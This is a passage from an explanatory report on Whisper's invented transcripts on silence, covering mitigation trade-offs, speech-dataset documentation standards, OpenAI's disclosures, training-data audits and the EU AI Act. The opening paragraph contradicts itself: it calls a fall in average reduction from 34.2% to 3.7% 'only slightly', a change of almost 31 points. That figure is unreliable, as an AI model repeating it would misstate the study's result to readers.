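That average includes the doubtful FSD50K rate of 21.35%, which the paper gives for both Whisper small and large-v3. The large-v3 figure may be the wrong one. In another of the paper's tests, large-v3's rate on FSD50K was 40.2% with a no-speech threshold of 0.7 but 21.4% at both 0.6 and 0.5, and it is odd for the rate to change so sharply and then not at all. Leaving out both models' FSD50K results changes the average reduction only slightly, from 34.2% to 3.7%, so the main conclusion holds.

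The gate raised WER on clean audiobooks by about two percentage points. Discarding 2.9% of the clips could account for the whole increase, so the gate probably does little harm to the transcripts it keeps.

The trade-off between removing invented text and rejecting real speech differs between models. With the gate, Whisper medium rejected an average of 7.0% of speech clips. Lowering its no-speech threshold to 0.4 instead removed more than half of the invented text and rejected 0.8% of speech clips.

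### What false rejections cost

In a recording with 200 non-speech segments and 800 speech segments, the original large-v3 model would invent text for about 88 of the non-speech segments, based on its 44.25% rate on ESC-50. Gated projection lowers that rate to 8.38%, or about 17 segments. In the tests that the researchers used to choose the settings, the gated method rejected 1.85% of speech clips, which would be about 15 of the 800 speech segments. The rates on new clips were 1.40% and 2.86%, which would be about 11 and 23 segments.

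The method thus prevents about 72 inventions and discards about 15 pieces of speech. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose speech than to gain an invented sentence. Let s be the share of segments without speech, R the reduction in the hallucination rate, F the false-rejection rate and w the harm of a lost segment relative to an invented one. The method does more good than harm if:

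s × R > w × (1 − s) × F

In this example, the two sides are equal when w is about 4.8. If the two errors are equally harmful, the method is worthwhile only when more than about 5% of the segments contain no speech. An audiobook may not meet that condition, but a recording from a doctor's waiting room probably does.

The next table applies large-v3's average rates over all three sound collections to the same 1,000 segments. These averages include the doubtful FSD50K figure.

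| Method | Invented transcripts | Speech segments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 0 |
| WhisperX, with VAD | 10 | 0 |
| Gated projection | 8 | 11 to 23 |
| Projection on all segments | 2 | 84 to 92 |

On these figures, VAD is a better choice than gated projection because it loses no speech, although it allows two more hallucinations. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala argue that gated projection needs no separate detector, but it needs a second decoding pass for every doubtful segment. It may be more useful as a second check on audio that a detector has let through, though they did not test that combination.

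#### Quiet, halting and impaired speakers

All these false-rejection rates come from people reading audiobooks aloud, so they are probably too low for someone who whispers, stops to search for words or has slurred speech. A segment that is mostly pause resembles silence, so its no-speech probability is more likely to exceed the 0.05 gate.

The audiobook results are weak evidence that gated projection may reject more speech when clips are harder to recognize. With this method, Whisper small rejected 0.4% of clean clips and 2.6% of harder ones, and Whisper medium rejected 4.1% and 10.0%. Large-v3 instead rejected a smaller share of the harder clips, and even those contain fluent reading. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, some commercial services already left out more than a quarter of a whispering speaker's words.

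If the software wrongly rejected 10% of a group's 800 speech segments, it would discard 80, more than the 72 inventions it prevented. The same people may gain the most from these methods, because long pauses also seem to make Whisper invent text more often. Even if the average false rejection rate is low, the methods could therefore replace invented text with missing speech for people with aphasia. None of the studies of VAD, phrase filters or activation changes discussed here measured false rejections separately for such speakers. Researchers could do so by running the methods on existing recordings of people who have aphasia or stutter, with the settings they had chosen on ordinary speech.

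### Flagging text instead of deleting it

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that software could keep uncertain segments and flag them for a person or another model to check. If a flagged segment contains a patient's quiet "no", someone can listen and restore the word, whereas deleting the segment would leave no sign in the transcript that anything was missing.

In the example with 1,000 segments, gated projection newly rejects about 87, of which 15 contain speech. If each segment lasts ten seconds, a reviewer has to listen to less than 15 minutes of a nearly three-hour recording. However, gated projection would miss about 17 segments with invented text, and the reviewer would have no reason to check them.

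Flagging also makes a stricter setting practical, since a false alarm adds only ten seconds of listening. At the ESC-50 rates, applying projection to all segments would leave about three hallucinations unflagged and add 170 to 177 segments to the review, or just under half an hour of audio. Using the same setting to delete segments would have removed more than 80 segments of speech.

Flagging doubtful text for review only works if someone has the time and the recording to check it. If a medical scribe company deletes its audio, the clinician sees a warning that nobody can resolve. Live captions leave no time for review, but the software could show doubtful words in a different style so that a deaf reader can ask the speaker to repeat them. If a language model summarises the transcript, the developer has to make sure that the flags reach the model and appear in the summary. Otherwise, a doubtful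 sentence can appear in a medical note as an ordinary statement.

Deleting suspect text is more reasonable when an invented command could do harm and the speaker can easily repeat a lost one, as with a voice assistant. It is also reasonable for phrases that are very unlikely to have been spoken, such as a subtitling credit in the transcript of a consultation. Flagging is the safer default for court records, medical notes and interviews with people whose speech is hard to recognise.

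## Documenting speech datasets and models

A hospital can test a speech recogniser before buying it, but a test covers only the recordings that someone thought to include. Good documentation can warn the hospital of faults that the test misses, because many faults start in the training data.

Developers use three main kinds of document. One is the datasheet, a structured record of a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of characteristics and test results. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. If the data is about people, the creators also answer further questions, such as whether those people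 knew it was being collected, according to the summary of the standard in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 specifically for documenting language data. The statements cover why a dataset's creators chose the material, which varieties of a language it contains, who the speakers and annotators are, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote.

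A model card describes a trained model. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish one for each model, listing its intended uses, training data and limitations, with test results broken down by groups of people. OpenAI's *Model Card* for the 2022 Whisper models follows their proposal.

### Questions specific to speech

Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, added 28 questions about speech to the original datasheet. In shortened form, they are:

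| Stage | Questions for the dataset's creators |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Does the name describe the contents? Is the speech read aloud, spontaneous or both? How did you choose which groups of speakers to cover? |
| Composition | How many hours did you collect, and why did you leave any out? How many hours, speakers and words remain? How do you define accents, dialects and other groups? How much speech comes from each? How much has transcripts? Are there images or video? Do speakers switch languages? What are the topics? Does emotional content alter the speakers' voices? Does the content impose religious, political or cultural values? |
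| Collection | Are the recordings new or downloaded? Did you use the same equipment and setting throughout? Is there background noise? Did interviewers ask fair and neutral questions? Did speakers agree to the release of details about them, such as a disability? |
| Processing | Did you remove or adjust noise? Who transcribed the speech, and how well did they know the dialect? How consistent were they, and how did you check? Which software did you use, and are there timestamps? What were the transcription rules, for example for swearing? Did you add other annotations? |
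| Use and distribution | Did you remove personal information from the transcripts, the audio or both? Can researchers request any private parts? Is there a sample, and how representative is it? What other documents exist? |

The researchers based these questions on 178 studies and 220 existing speech datasets. Fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only 3% included non-binary speakers.

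They also tried to complete the new datasheet for five well-known datasets and couldn't answer many of the questions. None of the datasets' creators had documented whether the recordings contained highly emotional or sensitive speech. Only CORAAL's creators, who collected the interviews with African American speakers, had specified how they removed personal information. The creators of VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, hadn't explained how they chose the recordings or trained their transcribers.

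Three of the datasets also define accent differently. Common Voice lets volunteers describe their own, VoxPopuli uses the speaker's country of origin, and LibriSpeech uses how accurately a recogniser for standard English transcribed each reader. The LibriSpeech definition is nearly circular for studying recognition errors, because it counts a voice as accented when a recogniser transcribes it poorly.

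Most of the 28 questions concern the speakers, the recordings or privacy. None covers how much of the audio contains no speech, or what the transcripts contain there, although Whisper may have learnt its sign-offs from those passages. The original datasheet has a general question about errors and noise in the data, but dataset creators would mention captions over silence there only if they had thought to look for them.

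### What OpenAI published about Whisper

OpenAI was fairly open about Whisper's faults but gave few details about its training data. The table combines information from the 2022 paper by Radford and colleagues and OpenAI's *Whisper* model card.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 680,000 hours, with the hours for each language and task | Hours for each dialect or accent |
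| Sources | The recordings and transcripts came from the internet | The websites, and the shares of films, lectures, podcasts and so on |
| Speakers | A warning that accuracy may vary with accent, gender, race and age | Who the speakers were, and how many |
| Filters | A description of each step | Most thresholds, and how much each step removed |
| Audio without speech | OpenAI sampled it at a tenth of the normal rate | How much there was |
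| Failures | Whisper can invent text, repeat itself and do worse in languages with little data | How often it invents text |
| Uses | Advice against high-risk uses and against transcribing people without their consent | Test results from high-risk settings |

The missing amount of audio without speech makes it hard to explain Whisper's errors on silence. If a share q of all segments had no speech and OpenAI kept a tenth of them, their share of the training data would be:

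q / (10 − 9q)

This is about 0.5% if q is 5%, and 2.4% if q is 20%. Unless outsiders know q, they can't tell whether Whisper was trained on too little audio without speech.

Even the total size of Whisper's training set is unclear. Radford and colleagues trained the model on 1,048,576 batches of 256 segments, or about 2.2 million hours, and describe this as two to three passes over the data. One pass would then be between 750,000 and 1.1 million hours, more than the reported 680,000. Segments without speech, or windows only partly filled with audio, could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

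OpenAI disclosed less about its later training data. The *Whisper* card for large-v3 gives only the total hours of web-labelled and machine-transcribed audio, with no breakdown by language, and its opening paragraph still gives the old figure of 680,000 hours. The card repeats the 2022 description of the model's limitations, so it doesn't explain how four million hours of machine-transcribed audio affected the errors.

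The European Open Source AI Index's April 2026 entry for *Whisper* links to the weights, the paper and a model card. Its datasheet field is empty, and it lists the data sources as not fully documented.

#### Comparison with Common Voice and Canary

Common Voice's documentation covers speakers and content better than OpenAI's does, because volunteers supply details about themselves and read set sentences. It is weaker on equipment, as Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found no exact record of which microphones people used. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which couldn't ask the people in millions of web recordings about their accents.

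NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, from 2025, is closer to Whisper in purpose and scale. Sekoyan and colleagues reported that about 2% of its training data contained no speech. OpenAI left this figure out for Whisper, but NVIDIA's example shows that a commercial developer can publish it. Companies that only sell access to their models may have less reason to describe them than NVIDIA, which gives Canary's weights away.

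### Failures that documentation could have predicted

Mislabelled languages are the easiest failure to predict from documentation. Radford and colleagues published the hours of training data for each language, so a careful reader could have noticed the implausible amount of Welsh. The test results were another clue, since Whisper large-v2's translations on FLEURS scored 32 BLEU from French and 28 from Russian, but only 13 from Welsh.

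Readers could similarly have used a table of hours by accent to anticipate high error rates for some speakers. Web captions rarely identify the speaker's accent, so developers would have to estimate it with software or write "unknown". Even "unknown" would be useful to a company with many Nigerian customers, because the company would know to run its own test.

If OpenAI had published the most common captions over quiet audio in the model's training data, developers could have predicted that it would produce sign-offs and subtitling credits when given silence. A list with "thanks for watching" at the top would have given them a good reason to test for this. They couldn't have worked out from the list how often the model writes the phrase, because that also depends on clip length and software settings.

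Invented narratives are much harder to predict. Frieske and Shi's experiments suggest that a sentence like the one about a mixing bowl may not appear in any caption. If a developer published the share of misaligned captions, readers could expect some invented text, but they couldn't predict its subject.

OpenAI warned in Whisper's 2022 model card that the model might output words nobody had spoken. It blamed noisy training data and suggested that the model mixes predicting the next likely word with transcribing the audio. Even a complete description of the training captions would not have revealed the second possible cause, because it concerns how the model works.

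### Audits of training data

An audit measures the data directly, so the documentation doesn't have to rely on what its creators remember or suspect.

#### Counting phrases over quiet audio

To find captions that nobody spoke, an auditor could run a voice activity detector over the recordings, collect the captions that fall in segments without speech, and compare how often each phrase appears there and in segments with speech. If "thanks for watching" appeared in 5% of segments without speech and 0.02% of segments with speech, it would be 250 times as common where there is no speech, which would suggest that caption writers add it when nobody says it.

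The count would also distinguish two faults that need different fixes. Credits and sign-offs would appear as a few phrases repeated many times, and a developer could delete them. Mistimed captions would appear as thousands of different ordinary sentences, which the developer would have to realign with the audio.

None of the studies discussed here ran this count on web captions. The phrase lists by Barański and colleagues and by Koluguri and colleagues show what Whisper writes, but not how often the same words appeared over silence in its training data. Researchers could run the count on an open collection such as OLMoASR.

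#### Checking samples by hand

A small random sample is enough to reveal common faults. If half of the recordings labelled Welsh are really English, an auditor who listens to five has a 97% chance of hearing English. An auditor needs to check about 3,000 segments for a 95% chance of finding a credit that appears in one segment in 1,000. The 100 segments that Galvez and colleagues had checked were enough to show that many transcripts were poor, but probably too few to reveal such a credit.

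Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a study of German speech recognition that traced more than 15% of apparent recognition errors to mistakes in the reference transcripts. They add that annotators who don't speak the dialect often make errors, so an audit of Jamaican speech, for example, needs Jamaican listeners.

#### Comparing captions with a second recogniser

OpenAI and the developers of OLMoASR used this method to filter their captions. For an audit, they would also have to publish how many captions from each type of source failed and why. OpenAI described the kinds of faults it found but not how common they were.

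To catch errors that the captions and the recogniser share, an auditor should use a recogniser trained on different transcripts and hand-check some of the captions that match its output.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Copyright is probably the biggest obstacle to documenting training data. If a developer lists the websites it copied, the owners of the recordings can more easily sue. Rights holders could answer that this is a reason to require the list, because they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. But much of the information that predicts failures, such as the share of silence, the hours of each genre and the results of hand checks, doesn't identify any work. Phrase counts are more likely to, since a subtitling credit can point to a source, though Whisper already outputs some of these credits.

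Developers may also fear that competitors will copy a successful mixture of data. This concern is less justified for Whisper than for most models, because OLMoASR came close to Whisper's accuracy with captions from the public internet. A company that paid for private recordings has more to lose, though it could publish totals without naming its suppliers.

The cost of documenting a speech dataset depends on what the developer wants to know. Checking 3,000 segments of 30 seconds each, or 25 hours of audio, would cost about $1,250 at the $50 an hour that Galvez and colleagues estimated for transcription. Identifying the accent of every speaker in 680,000 hours of audio would be far more expensive and could harm people's privacy. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn that publishing health details or wrong guesses about someone's identity can hurt that person. A developer can avoid much of the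 expense and risk by estimating totals from a sample and not publishing labels for individuals.

There is good evidence for the objection that nobody reads these documents. Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were rushing to adopt tools based on Whisper despite OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses. A warning can also protect the developer more than the public. Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* that a spokesperson pointed to that advice when researchers criticised Whisper for making up text. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's rules prohibit some high-stakes uses of its hosted service, but the card only makes recommendations for the open weights.

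Documentation can help even if few people read it, provided that those few include buyers, auditors and regulators who can demand changes. They also have to enforce their own rules. Ontario, for example, approved five vendors of medical scribes without the risk assessments it required. Numbers are also harder to ignore than general warnings. A hospital could compare two recognisers by their hallucination rates on the same recordings, but not by a warning that text "may" be invented.

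The objections therefore apply most strongly to naming every source and describing every speaker, and only weakly to publishing totals and audit results, which would have been enough to reveal the Welsh error and probably the sign-offs.

### Transcription models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission released a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025.

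Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, so its provider doesn't have to publish the summary. The Commission normally presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. But Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that transcription-only models are excluded even above that threshold, because their purpose is too narrow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* and the law firm Freshfields describe the same exclusion. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could take a different view.

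Whisper large-v3 would probably be below the threshold anyway. OpenAI trained its 1.55 billion parameters for two passes over 5 million hours, or 1.2 billion segments of 30 seconds. Each segment has 1,500 time steps of audio and at most a few hundred text tokens, so 2,000 positions is a generous estimate. With the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per position, the total is:

6 × (1.55 × 10⁹) × 2,000 × (1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

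This is about a fifth of the final threshold, but above the 10²² that Freshfields says the Commission proposed in its draft. Whisper can both transcribe speech and translate it into English, but these two closely related tasks are far from the broad range of abilities the guidelines describe.

Models that answer questions, write text and transcribe speech are more likely to count as general-purpose. Freshfields points out that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality, and that a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is versatile enough. The position is less clear when a company builds a transcription service from such a model. The company may have to summarise the original model's training data, but that summary covers text, images and other data, so it could contain very little about captions.
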